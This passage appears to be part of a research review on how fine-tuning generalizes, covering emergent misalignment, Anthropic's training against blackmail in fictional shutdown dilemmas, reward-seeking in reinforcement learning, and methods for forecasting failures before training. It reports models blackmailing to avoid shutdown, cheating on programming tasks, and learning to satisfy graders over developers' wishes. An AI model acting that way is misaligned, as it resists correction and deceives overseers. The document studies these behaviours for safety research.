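Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that harmful fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep characters apart. They had models from four families answer a questionnaire about moral values ten times as each of 100 characters. Training on insecure code raised the share of GPT-4o's answers at either end of the scale from 19% to 73%. The models also contradicted themselves more often when repeating a question in the same role, although they lost little or no general knowledge.

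Training on secure code had much of the same effect. It raised GPT-4o's share of extreme answers to 48%, and across the four families it cut the measure of consistency by 60%, compared with 75% for insecure code. Yet GPT-4o remained as well aligned after secure code as before. Most of the loss of consistency therefore seems to come from fine-tuning in general, and the study doesn't show that the additional loss from insecure code causes misaligned answers. Costa and Vicente present the collapse as accompanying a shift of persona, which is about as much as their evidence supports.

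*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues that fine-tuning on insecure code erodes the alignment that post-training had added, and Kaplan takes the same view. This would link emergent misalignment to safety drift without assuming that the model acquires a new persona. But the models that Vetter and colleagues trained on correct advice, with the same settings, gave misaligned answers at most 0.42% of the time. Harmful examples would therefore have to erode alignment far more than harmless ones, and the erosion account doesn't explain why. It also doesn't easily explain misalignment in the model that had never been post-trained, which had little alignment to lose.

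The persona account has the best experimental support so far, because adding the structures it describes strengthens the behaviour and removing them weakens it. Li and colleagues' results limit the account by showing that the persona shift is stronger on inputs close to the training data and differs between datasets.

### When good behaviour stays narrow

Developers would like desired behaviour to spread as easily. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes did serious harm in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to correct this in its own models.

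To reduce the misbehaviour, the team generated tens of thousands of dilemmas like those in the test and kept about 10,000 responses in which the model did not take the harmful option. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on these responses reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. The responses often ignored the temptation without saying what was wrong with it. Training on responses that discussed the model's values and reasons reduced the rate to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%.

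Despite this apparent success, the training did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which cover a much wider range of situations. The team warns that such training can make a problem harder to detect without removing much of it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained partly on such cases, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. It still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, although the two models differ in many other ways.

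A dataset in which the model advised users facing ethical dilemmas worked better, even though it looked much less like the test. The model had nothing to gain in these conversations and no action to take. About 3 million tokens of them lowered the rate on the original test as much as 85 million tokens of test-like cases had, and the resulting model also did best in the audits. The quality of the advice was crucial, since the rate was 19% when the team skipped a final step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit the principles Anthropic had written for it.

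In another experiment, training on documents about those principles, together with stories about AIs that behave well, reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though none of the documents or stories was about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. Most of these experiments used older Claude models, and Anthropic's own tests and training methods may have affected the results, so other developers may not see gains as large.

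In December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote for Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This less encouraging assessment is a judgement by people who work with the models, not a measured rate, but it came seven months after the successes in *Teaching Claude Why*.

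A 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, which Kaplan also summarises, found both broad and narrow effects of training in one model. The model learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning and then misbehaved in six unrelated evaluations. Further safety training in chat made it look well behaved there, but it still misbehaved in tasks where it acted as an agent.

Good behaviour can spread too. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) describes work at OpenAI that used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios. The trained model improved on several unrelated alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien reproduced the main results with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, but found much weaker effects in other models. They suspect that their training data were not good enough for newer models, which also had less room to improve.

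### How traits spread in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning offers a more exact way to think about spread, because a trait becomes more common only if the answers that show it earn higher rewards, or if it comes along with something else that does. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a simple formula for GRPO, which compares several answers to the same prompt. Let π be the share of answers that show a trait and Ā the average advantage of those answers, meaning how far their rewards lie above the group's average in standard deviations. Each batch of training then strengthens the trait by

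Δθ = κη · π · Ā

where κη is a constant that depends on the training set-up. Advantages average zero within a group. If answers with the trait score g standard deviations above the others, Ā is therefore (1 − π)g, and the gain is proportional to π(1 − π)g.

With g = 1, a trait in half the answers gains about 25 times as much per batch as a trait in 1% of them. A rare trait can therefore stay rare for a long time even if it increases reward, while one that is common at the start can spread much faster. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes the same rich-get-richer pattern. The base model matters here too, because it determines how common each trait is when reinforcement learning begins. But in the Beam team's 318 training runs, some behaviours became much more or less common, and combining the starting share with the advantage gave better predictions than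 the starting share alone.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts, for example, that for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments over tricks that work in one.

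Training in many environments can teach a model a general strategy even if the model initially uses it much less often than tricks that each work in only one environment. Suppose training consists of 1,000 batches. If they all come from one environment, a trick that works only there can earn rewards in all 1,000, just like a general strategy. If the batches are split evenly across 50 environments, each trick can earn rewards in only 20 batches, while the general strategy can still earn them in all 1,000.

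The general strategy a model learns may not be the one the developer wants. A model could learn to work out what the grader will reward and provide that, which would earn reward in every environment with a grader. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, this kind of reward-seeking came to dominate when training was varied enough, even from a very low starting probability.

Evidence from real models is mixed. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run and taught each that its grader rewarded one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Versions from later in the run were more likely to do what the grader rewarded. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same with Olmo 3 and found no such effect. Neither study tested the prediction about variety, which would require changing the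 number of environments while keeping the amount of training fixed.

### Whether one account covers both failures

Part of the contrast between the two failures comes from the standards people apply. Harmful behaviour is alarming even if it spreads only a little, but good behaviour has to spread nearly everywhere to be useful. After training on insecure code, 6% of GPT-4o's answers to the wider set of questions were misaligned, and researchers call the change broad because the rate before training was close to zero. Nobody would call a safety measure broad if it worked in 6% of new situations.

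The formula for persona odds suggests one reason for the difference that remains. Training examples should change a model's general character only if they help distinguish one character from another. Insecure code given to an unsuspecting user does this, but a response that ignores a chance to blackmail someone does not, because many characters would respond that way, including one that hadn't noticed the chance. Advice that explains why blackmail is wrong is much stronger evidence of the adviser's character. This fits the improvement from 15% to 3% when Anthropic's team added reasons to its training examples. It also fits their finding that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the fictional scenario had a name other than Claude, perhaps because its good behaviour was partly tied to the Claude character.

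But the test-like examples with reasons should also have improved the audit results, and they did not. Li and colleagues' account, in which the effects of training fade with distance from the training data, easily explains that failure. It is harder to reconcile with the better results from the conversations about users' dilemmas, which looked less like the test. However, Kutasov and colleagues judged that resemblance by the kind of situation, and these conversations and the test may be closer in the model's internal representation than they look to a person.

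Selection among computations the model already has may better explain both outcomes. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, suggests describing a model by the computations that influence its actions, which gain or lose influence during training. On this view, training strengthens whichever existing computation most easily produces the wanted output, and the change spreads as far as the model uses that computation. The easiest way to produce insecure code may be a disposition to harm the user, which would also affect other tasks. Consistent with this, Soligo and colleagues, cited by Li and colleagues, found that broad misalignment was easier to train than misalignment confined to one task. For a model that already behaves well in most situations, the easiest way to pass a blackmail test may be to recognise blackmail tests, which would change little of its other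 behaviour.

Variety should then increase spread in fine-tuning as well as in reinforcement learning. Nadaf found a small effect. Spreading a fixed amount of harmful data over four domains moved the model's probabilities further towards misaligned answers than adding together the changes from four separately trained models did. The share of misaligned answers was 26.9% with four domains and 15.4% on average with one, but that difference could be due to chance. Anthropic's team also got a modest improvement when it varied its safety training by adding descriptions of tools that the model never needed to use.

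The selection account is weak because it can fit almost any result afterwards, since one can always say that the pattern that spread was the easiest to strengthen. It would become a real explanation if someone could measure, in the base model, which patterns a dataset will strengthen and how widely the model uses them. Anthropic's two datasets would be a good test of such a measurement. Both fixed the blackmail problem, but only the conversations about users' dilemmas clearly helped elsewhere, so the measurement should differ between them before any training.

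## Forecasting failures before the model is trained

Suppose the hospital has chosen a base model and collected its notes and summaries, but has not started training. It wants to know how likely the finished tool is to flatter its users, invent facts or hide its uncertainty. A forecast takes a base model B, a dataset D and a named failure F, and gives the probability that fine-tuning B on D will make F clearly more common. The forecast is useful if it costs less than training and testing the model and is accurate enough to justify changing the data or the base model.

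In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen and colleagues turned this task into a benchmark, AlignmentForecastBench, with more than 5,000 questions. Each question combines one of 17 models, one of 32 datasets and one of 16 failures.

### Deciding what counts as a failure

Ten of the datasets each contain 1,000 examples of one fault in one subject, such as flattery in business advice or invented statistics in medical answers. The team kept only examples that one model classified as faulty and a safety monitor did not flag. Six more contain correct answers to factual questions. The other sixteen come from two public collections of ordinary conversations and instructions, UltraChat and Dolci. The team left some of these unaltered and mixed faulty examples into the rest, usually as 10%, 25% or 50% of the data.

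To measure a failure, Chen and colleagues wrote 200 multiple-choice questions with one misaligned answer each. A model answered every question 20 times, and its failure rate was the share of misaligned answers. Fine-tuning counted as having caused the failure only if the rise in this rate passed two tests. The rise had to be consistent enough across the 200 questions to be statistically significant. It also had to be larger than harmless training would explain:

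rise > μ + K·s

Here μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the changes after fine-tuning the same model on the six factual datasets, and K is a multiplier chosen for each model to keep false positives at or below 5%. Suppose harmless training raises a model's rate of flattery by 1 percentage point on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and K is 2. A rise of 1.8 points would then not count as a failure, but a rise of 2.5 points could.

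This is a stricter label than a simple before-and-after comparison, but it still depends on the test. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that measured rates of emergent misalignment change with the questions, the judge and the cut-off scores. In their tests of eight models and 13 datasets, models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways. A forecaster trained on multiple-choice labels learns to predict multiple-choice answers, which may be a poor guide to what a model does in a long conversation.

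### Four signals and a regression

Chen and colleagues' best forecaster uses four signals, all available before anyone fine-tunes the target model. The first, r, is how often the failure appeared in earlier fine-tuning runs on other models and datasets. To get the second, c, an AI agent samples 100 to 200 of the training examples and reports any suspicious patterns, and another model scores how consistently the data push towards the failure. The third, m, is the dataset's highest c across the 16 failures. The fourth, u, is how often the base model already picks the misaligned answer.

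A logistic regression combines them into a probability:

p = σ(−1.97 + 0.96r − 0.50c + 2.40m − 0.19u)

Each signal is measured in standard deviations from its average in the training cases, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in item response theory. If all four signals are average, p is about 12%. If c and m are both one standard deviation above average, p rises to 48%. If r is also 1, meaning the failure has been unusually common in the past, p reaches 71%.

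The negative weight on c is a side effect of its 0.97 correlation with m. It is not evidence that data aimed at a failure made that failure less likely. When the team removed c and refitted the regression, the forecasts were just as good. The large weight on m is what one would expect from emergent misalignment.

The team fitted the regression to 2,336 cases from 12 weaker models and 20 datasets. It then tested the forecaster on 426 cases that combined the five strongest models with nine new datasets. This was a demanding test because both the models and the data were unfamiliar. Fine-tuning caused the failure in 95 of these cases, or 22%. However, the test is smaller than the number of cases suggests, because they come from only 27 fine-tuned models and six of the nine datasets are versions of UltraChat.

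### How accurate the forecasts were

Chen and colleagues report three measures of accuracy. One is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen failure received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case that did not fail. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The best forecaster scored 0.801. Pairing each of the 95 failures with each of the 331 other cases gives 31,445 pairs, and this forecaster ranked about 25,200 of them correctly.

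AUROC depends only on the ranking, so dividing every forecast by ten would not change it. The Brier score also penalizes probabilities that are too high or too low. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the failure occurred and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the failure occurs and 0.64 if it does not, so lower is better. Forecasting 22% every time would have scored about 0.173 on these cases, and the best forecaster scored 0.134.

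Balanced accuracy, which applies to yes-or-no forecasts, is the average of two shares: the failures that the forecaster correctly predicts and the cases without failure that it correctly identifies. Always predicting "no failure" would be right 78% of the time here but would have a balanced accuracy of only 50%. The best forecaster's balanced accuracy was 69.7%.

| Forecaster | AUROC | Brier score |
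|---|---|---|
| Regression on the four signals | 0.801 | 0.134 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four signals | 0.785 | 0.206 |
| Frontier models, given results from weaker models trained on the same data | 0.72 to 0.76 | no data |
| Past rate of the failure alone | 0.713 | 0.153 |
| Inkling, an open model fine-tuned to forecast | 0.682 | 0.165 |
| 17 frontier models, prompted directly | 0.48 to 0.65 | no data |
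| Target models forecasting their own behaviour | 0.448 | no data |

The directly prompted models saw 100 training examples, a definition of the failure and the target's current failure rate. All 17 did worse than a forecaster that ignored the data and used only the past rate of the failure. Unlike the regression, they had no training labels to show how large a rise had to be to count. But GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well as the regression when given the four signals, so much of its earlier weakness came from failing to extract the right information from the dataset. The models' forecasts of their own behaviour were worse than guessing, but this is weak evidence about introspection because the target models were also less capable than the others.

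The past rate does well partly because some failures are much more common than others, which does not help the hospital choose between two datasets. When Chen and colleagues compared datasets for one failure at a time, the past rate alone scored exactly 0.500. Adding the base model's failure rate raised this to 0.700, and reading the data raised it to about 0.80, so reading the data is worth the effort when choosing between datasets.

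The forecaster is much worse at predicting which base model will react badly to a given dataset, because three of its four signals are the same for every base model and the fourth has little weight. Yet in the training cases, up to 40% of the variation in outcomes came from particular combinations of model and dataset, although some of that is noise. The code examples nearly eliminated refusals in one Llama model but barely affected a Qwen model, and the forecaster would miss that kind of difference.

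### What a warning is worth

Even a fairly accurate forecaster gives many false warnings when failures are uncommon. Let q be the share of cases that fail, s the sensitivity (the share of failures that draw a warning) and t the specificity (the share of harmless cases that get an all-clear). The probability that a warning is correct is

s·q / (s·q + (1 − t)(1 − q))

Chen and colleagues report the average of s and t, 69.7%, but not the two values separately. If both equal that average, 1,000 cases with a failure rate of 22% would come out as follows.

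| | Warning | All-clear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure occurs | 153 | 67 | 220 |
| No failure | 236 | 544 | 780 |
| Total | 389 | 611 | 1,000 |

About 39% of the warnings are correct, and so are about 89% of the all-clears. If every case got an all-clear, 78% would be correct. A warning therefore raises the estimated risk of failure from 22% to 39%, and an all-clear lowers it to 11%. That is enough to decide which datasets someone should inspect first, but an 11% risk is still too high for the hospital to skip testing the finished model.

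The share of warnings that are correct also depends on how common failures are in the data being checked. The benchmark's failure rate is high because the team put faults into many of the datasets. If only 2% of cases failed among ordinary hospital datasets, and s and t stayed the same, fewer than 5% of warnings would be correct. Checking for many failures also produces more false warnings. With a false-alarm rate of 30%, a harmless dataset checked for 16 failures would get about five false warnings on average.

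The hospital could reduce false alarms by acting only on high probabilities, but it would then miss more failures. The regression's probabilities are fairly reliable for this purpose. They differed from the observed failure rate by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.11 to 0.12 for the directly prompted frontier models.

### Removing the examples behind a forecast

A forecast is more useful if it helps to repair the data. Chen and colleagues built a program that forecasts each failure, has a classifier delete examples that show the likely failures, and repeats until every forecast is no higher than it would be for harmless data. The classifier is given the forecast and the reasons for it. In a test mixture, it caught only 21% of the deliberately poor coding help, up from 2% without that information.

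The team then applied the program to 1,000 ordinary UltraChat conversations that had passed OpenAI's filter, and it deleted 244 of them. Four models trained on the remaining 756 were all slightly less misaligned on the multiple-choice tests than copies trained on the full set. The average reduction across failures was 1.1 percentage points for Qwen3.5-4B and less than 0.3 points for the other three.

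Deleting 244 conversations at random is a fairer comparison, since less training alone could reduce the harm. Filtering by forecast did better than random deletion for two models and worse for GPT-4.1, and for another model both effects were too small to measure. The benefit was clearer when the team replaced a tenth of the conversations with flattering business advice. Filtering then removed 26% of the misalignment caused by training in one model and 59% in another.

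The benefit was unclear in open-ended conversations. The team used Petri, a tool in which one model holds long conversations with the target and a judge then rates how concerning the target's behaviour was, from 1 to 10. Over 1,500 conversations, GPT-4.1 averaged 2.82 before fine-tuning, 2.95 after training on all the data and 2.91 after training on the filtered data. The last two averages are too close to distinguish, and filtering showed no advantage in shorter conversations. Filtering by forecast therefore seems most useful when a dataset contains a concentration of bad examples, and there is little evidence yet that it improves ordinary data.

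### Forecasts from the model's internal activity

Anyone who has a model's weights can also examine how it represents the data or the test questions before training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used representations of test questions to predict which ones would draw bad answers after training. They fine-tuned Qwen models with LoRA on narrow sets of faulty examples, such as risky financial advice. For each test question, they recorded the model's activations before fine-tuning and measured how strongly these lay along 150 directions. They then fitted a regression from these measurements to the fine-tuned model's scores on some questions and used it to predict the scores on the rest.

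The earlier activity explained 20% to 50% of the variance in the later scores, a substantial share given that it was measured before the harmful training. But the regression is fitted to the fine-tuned model's own scores, so the hospital cannot use it to find out whether a new dataset is dangerous. More realistically, a team that has scored a few hundred answers could use it to choose further test questions by estimating which ones are likely to get bad answers.

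Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, attempted a forecast that needs no fine-tuned model. They run each training example through the base, record the internal activity at the last token and average the results to get h. They then ask the base a test question and change its activity a at each layer to

a + w·h

where w sets the strength. If training would push the model in roughly the direction of h, the altered base should answer somewhat like the fine-tuned model. The team tested this on data that carried hidden preferences but, after filtering, appeared unrelated to them. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each favourite.

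| Hidden preference | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for pandas and the United Kingdom were close. The Reagan forecast predicted the right direction but almost none of the change, and the New York forecast predicted the wrong direction. Fine-tuning on ordinary data with no hidden preference also cut the New York figure, to 0.8%. Something about training itself therefore changed the answer, and adding h to the activity did not reproduce that effect.

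For safety, the method correctly forecast a rise in unsafe answers on all four datasets tested, but it ranked the datasets badly. It gave both sets of everyday instructions a higher risk than both sets of code, but after training the order was the reverse. Wang and colleagues also reported the best result over a range of values for w, which may make the method look more accurate than it is. The Reagan forecast was about 20% at w = 2 but collapsed at w = 3, where the model began to write nonsense. The method took about a fifth to a quarter of the computing time of fine-tuning Qwen3-14B, a modest saving at this level of accuracy.

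Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, offer a more targeted approach. To get one, a researcher averages a model's internal activity over answers that show a trait, such as flattery, and subtracts the average over answers that do not. Call the result d. A natural score for a dataset is then

d · (h_data − h_base)

where h_data is the average activity for the answers in the dataset and h_base is the average for the base's own answers to the same prompts. A positive score means that the dataset's answers show more of the trait than the base's do, so training on them should strengthen it.

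Calculating this takes little compute, but it covers only traits for which someone has made a vector, and it assumes that training moves the model along that vector. Li and colleagues found nearly unrelated directions after training on medical advice and on insecure code, which suggests that a single vector for bad behaviour would miss some cases. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tracks seven trait directions at several points in training. Across seven datasets and four models, a single combination of the traits accounted for about 80% of the variation in how the models drifted. A developer could use this monitoring to stop a bad run early, but would have to start the run first.

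### Preference training and reinforcement learning

Most of these results concern supervised fine-tuning. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, studied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely than the rejected one. The model can learn any consistent difference between the preferred and rejected answers, whether or not the people who chose between them meant to teach it.

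The theory behind this kind of training makes the point exact. If π₀(y | x) is the base's probability of answer y to prompt x, r(x, y) is the reward, and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the base, the ideal trained model has probabilities proportional to

π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

Suppose answers with bold headings receive 0.1 more reward than equally good answers without them, and β is 0.05. The odds of bold headings then rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. A slight preference in the data can therefore become a strong tendency in the model.

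Bhalla and colleagues looked for such differences in Dolci's preference data, using features of Llama-3.1-8B's internal activity like those Vetter and colleagues studied. They grouped related features and counted how much more often each group appeared in preferred answers than in rejected ones. After training, they checked which groups had become more common in the model's own answers. Predictions from the preference data explained 90% of the variance in these changes across the dataset. Narrower predictions, about how answers to a particular kind of prompt would change, explained 58%.

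The search did not require anyone to specify a failure in advance. It found that some preferred answers complied with unsafe requests, and the trained model did become less safe. It also found a tendency to accept users' dubious theories about physics and a habit of adding links to answers on sensitive subjects. But the team chose these examples because they were striking, so they do not show how many other warnings would have been false. The 90% figure also comes from one model and one dataset, and the test prompts came from that same dataset. It is therefore evidence about what the model learns on familiar prompts more than about how it will behave on different ones.

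Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, measured that spread directly. They tried to strengthen each of 24 traits, such as cooperation or spitefulness, in three models, and measured how the other 23 changed. They used fine-tuning on 50 examples, reinforcement learning with GRPO, and instructions or examples in the prompt. The side effects averaged about a quarter the size of the intended change. Some would have been hard to guess. For example, training a model to be more cooperative made it more willing to comply with harmful requests.

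The table shows the rank correlation between several kinds of forecast and the measured side effects, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance.

| Basis of the forecast | Fine-tuning | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| The same training on other models | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Instructing the same model to show the trait | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| The reverse effect, of the second trait on the first | 0.18 | 0.56 |
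| Claude Opus 5.5, from a description of the experiment | about 0.35 | no data |

Qwen3.5-9B's predictions about itself correlated at only 0.23 with the results of fine-tuning. The side effects of fine-tuning and GRPO correlated at only 0.42, so a forecast for one method is a poor substitute for a forecast for the other. Hunter and colleagues ran each combination of trait, method and model only once, so some of the disagreement will be noise.

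Trial runs on other models were the best guide here, and they also helped in AlignmentForecastBench. When Chen and colleagues showed frontier models how weaker models had behaved after training on the same data, the AUROC rose from 0.57–0.64 to 0.72–0.76, with most of the gain coming from the first weaker model. The hospital may therefore learn more by fine-tuning one small, cheap model on its notes than by asking the best available chatbot for a prediction. Instructing the intended base model to show a trait costs even less and did nearly as well.

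### Forecasting how well the model will do its task

Researchers have tried for longer to predict whether a base will suit a new task at all. Early methods gave each base a transferability score, which was meant to rank bases without fine-tuning them. Nguyen, Hassner and colleagues (2020), in *LEEP*, proposed one for classifiers. It takes a classifier with its own set of labels z, such as kinds of animal, and runs the n examples of the new task through it once. The score is

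L = (1/n) Σᵢ log( Σ_z P(yᵢ | z) · N(xᵢ)_z )

Here N(xᵢ)_z is the probability that the old classifier assigns to label z for example xᵢ, and P(yᵢ | z) is how often the new label yᵢ goes with the old label z in the new data. The inner sum is the probability of the correct new label given only the old classifier's output. The best possible score is 0.

Suppose the hospital wants to separate urgent notes from routine ones, which are equally common, and has a classifier that sorts notes into cardiac and other. If the classifier gives "cardiac" a probability of 0.9 for every urgent note and 0.1 for every routine one, then P(urgent | cardiac) is 0.9 and P(urgent | other) is 0.1. The inner sum is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 for an urgent note and the same for a routine one, so L = log 0.82 = −0.20. A classifier that gave 0.5 to every note would score log 0.5 = −0.69.

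LEEP needs only one pass through the data, but it works only if the base learned from labelled data, as *A Multi-Stage Attentive Transfer Learning Framework for Improving COVID-19 Diagnosis* (2021) notes. This requirement excludes most foundation models. *LogME* (2021) avoids it by measuring how well a linear model on the base's features could explain the new labels. On nine image tasks, its rankings of ten models correlated with their actual performance at 0.48 to 0.86. Such scores can help in choosing a base, but they do not predict how accurate the adapted model will be.

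*TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) predicts the final score of a planned run from 24 features. Fourteen describe the dataset, including its size, the share of near-duplicates, the variety of its vocabulary and how well the base model predicts the text. The other ten come from a 100-step training trial, and include how quickly and steadily the error falls and how large the gradients are. A set of decision trees, fitted to past runs, predicts the score from these features.

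The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with LoRA more than 1,300 times and tested each result on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. On 370 runs not used to fit the predictor, its root mean squared error, a measure of typical error, was 1.47 percentage points, and 95.1% of its predictions were within 3 points. The error was 3.50 points with the dataset features alone and 3.38 with the trial features alone, so each group contained information the other lacked. Extrapolating from the trial's error curve gave an error of 7.43 points.

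This accuracy is impressive, but the test runs closely resembled the training runs. The team made its datasets from public collections such as Alpaca and Dolly by taking samples, selecting subjects or adding wrong labels, then split the runs at random into training and test sets. A hospital's notes would probably differ more from the data used to fit the predictor. The predictor also has to be fitted again for each base model, and few organisations can afford hundreds of runs to do that. The error was 5.02 points with 400 runs on Llama-3-8B, and 3.75 points with 450 runs on the much smaller Qwen2-0.5B.

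The success rate matters here, as it does for safety warnings. Luo and colleagues used the predictions to select runs predicted to reach a required score. The last column can be calculated from the other three.

| Required score | Runs that reached it | Runs selected | Successful runs among those selected, as a share of all successes | Share of selected runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
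| 55% | 38.2% | 36.1% | 94.5% | about 100% |
| 65% | 19.1% | 17.7% | 88.0% | about 95% |
| 70% | 2.9% | 8.8% | 84.0% | about 28% |

When the required score was 70%, most of the selected runs failed, even though the predictor was the same. Some error will remain however good the features are, because identical set-ups can produce quite different models, as *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction* (2026) observes.

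A hospital would also want to know whether its tool will repeat patients' notes word for word. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) shows that this is partly predictable. A passage counts as memorised if the fine-tuned model, given 50 tokens, reproduces the next 50 exactly. The forecast uses how well the base model already predicts the passage and how much a single training step improves that prediction. A classifier fitted to one fine-tuning run also worked for other subjects, model families and sizes. The experiments covered training on plain text, but not reinforcement learning or training on instructions with answers, so the result may not hold for notes paired with summaries.

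### Larger datasets and failures nobody has named

Chen and colleagues tested only datasets of 1,000 examples. TuneAhead's datasets ranged from 500 to 25,000 examples, still far fewer than the millions used in Olmo 3's post-training. Larger datasets are also more mixed, which is a particular problem for methods that average over the data. In *From Data to Behavior*, every example in the biased datasets carried the hidden preference. If only one in a hundred had carried it, the average would have moved only a hundredth as far from its value for ordinary data. The paper did not test such mixtures. An agent that reads a random sample of 200 examples could also miss the problem, since it would see no harmful examples about two-thirds of the time if one in 500 were harmful.

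Failures that nobody has named are even harder to predict. The regression in AlignmentForecastBench relies on how often each failure appeared in past runs, and a new kind of failure has no such record. Without that signal, the regression's AUROC fell from 0.797 to 0.655. The signal m is more promising because it had a correlation of 0.79 with the number of different failures that a dataset caused. It might therefore be used to predict that a dataset will do harm, though not which kind. Chen and colleagues suggest testing this by leaving some failures out of the training cases and checking whether the forecaster can still flag the datasets that cause them.

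## Estimating failures after adaptation and before release

Once the hospital has fine-tuned its model, it can test the model instead of guessing from the training data. Before doctors rely on the tool, the hospital needs to know how accurate it will be on notes from a new clinic, how bad its rarest failures will be, and which kinds of note it gets wrong. These questions need different methods. A tool that is right about 97% of notes may still miss every dangerous combination involving one uncommon drug. Listing the kinds of note it gets wrong doesn't show how often those errors will affect patients.

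### Accuracy on new data without labels

Suppose the hospital's tool correctly sorts 90% of the hospital's own held-out notes into urgent and routine. The hospital wants to use it at a clinic whose notes nobody has labelled. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found in *Agreement-on-the-Line* that one can often estimate accuracy on unlabelled data from a new setting by measuring how often several models agree.

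Their method builds on an earlier finding about distribution shift. When researchers plot many models' accuracy on new data against their accuracy on familiar data, the points often lie close to a straight line. The fit is better after the probit transform Φ⁻¹, which converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. If A is a model's accuracy on the old data and A′ its accuracy on the new data, then

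Φ⁻¹(A′) = a · Φ⁻¹(A) + b

Finding a and b this way requires labels for the new data. But Baek and colleagues found that agreement between pairs of neural networks usually follows nearly the same line as accuracy, and measuring agreement needs no labels. The hospital would train several models, record how often each pair gives the same answer on the old notes and on the clinic's notes, and fit a and b to those agreement rates. It would then put each model's known accuracy on the old notes into the formula to estimate its accuracy on the clinic's notes.

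Suppose, for illustration, that the line has slope a = 1 and intercept b = −0.6. Two models that agree on 92% of the old notes would then agree on 79% of the clinic's. The tool's 90% accuracy on the old notes is 1.28 on the probit scale. Adding the intercept gives 0.68, which converts back to an estimated accuracy of 75% on the clinic's notes.

The lines for accuracy and agreement matched well on most of the image datasets that Baek and colleagues tested. For satellite photographs, the slope was 0.952 for accuracy and 0.954 for agreement, and the intercepts were −0.163 and −0.121. Where the pattern held, the average error of the estimates was 2% or less. It did not hold for images of tumour tissue from different hospitals, where accuracy on familiar images explained only 26% of the variation in accuracy on new ones. The corresponding figure for agreement was 23%, so a tester without labels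 could have seen that the method did not apply.

### How a shared base breaks the estimate

The method works only if agreement falls along with accuracy, which requires the models to make different mistakes on the new data. Models lightly fine-tuned from the same base may make the same mistakes. Suppose the tool's true accuracy at the clinic is still 75%, but two models that agreed on 92% of the old notes agree on 90% of the clinic's because they are often wrong together. The intercept of the agreement line is then −0.1 instead of −0.6, and the estimated accuracy is 88%. The agreement points can still fall exactly on a straight line, so the check that worked for the tumour images would not reveal the error.

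Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, tested this with models that are now mainly of historical interest. They adapted one base model many times and varied one thing between runs: the random starting weights of the new output layer, the order of the training data, or which tenth of the data each run used. The table gives the error of the estimates as a percentage of the true score, so an error of 14.64% on a true accuracy of 60% is about 9 percentage points.

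| What differed between runs | CLIP, corrupted images (CIFAR10C) | Questions about Amazon reviews | Questions about Reddit posts | Sentence pairs (SNLI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights of the output layer | 14.64 | 6.34 | 3.48 | 11.70 |
| Order of the data | 37.01 | 10.30 | 9.59 | 15.40 |
| Choice of data | 35.85 | 16.21 | 13.94 | 15.50 |

Random output layers gave the lowest error on every test. With the other two kinds of variation, the models agreed too often on the new data, as in the invented example. The CLIP results in the table come from linear probes. When the team instead lightly fine-tuned all of CLIP's weights, random output layers still gave the lowest error, but it was 29.37%, compared with 33.57% for different subsets of the data. For networks trained from scratch over many passes through the data, each of the three kinds of variation was enough.

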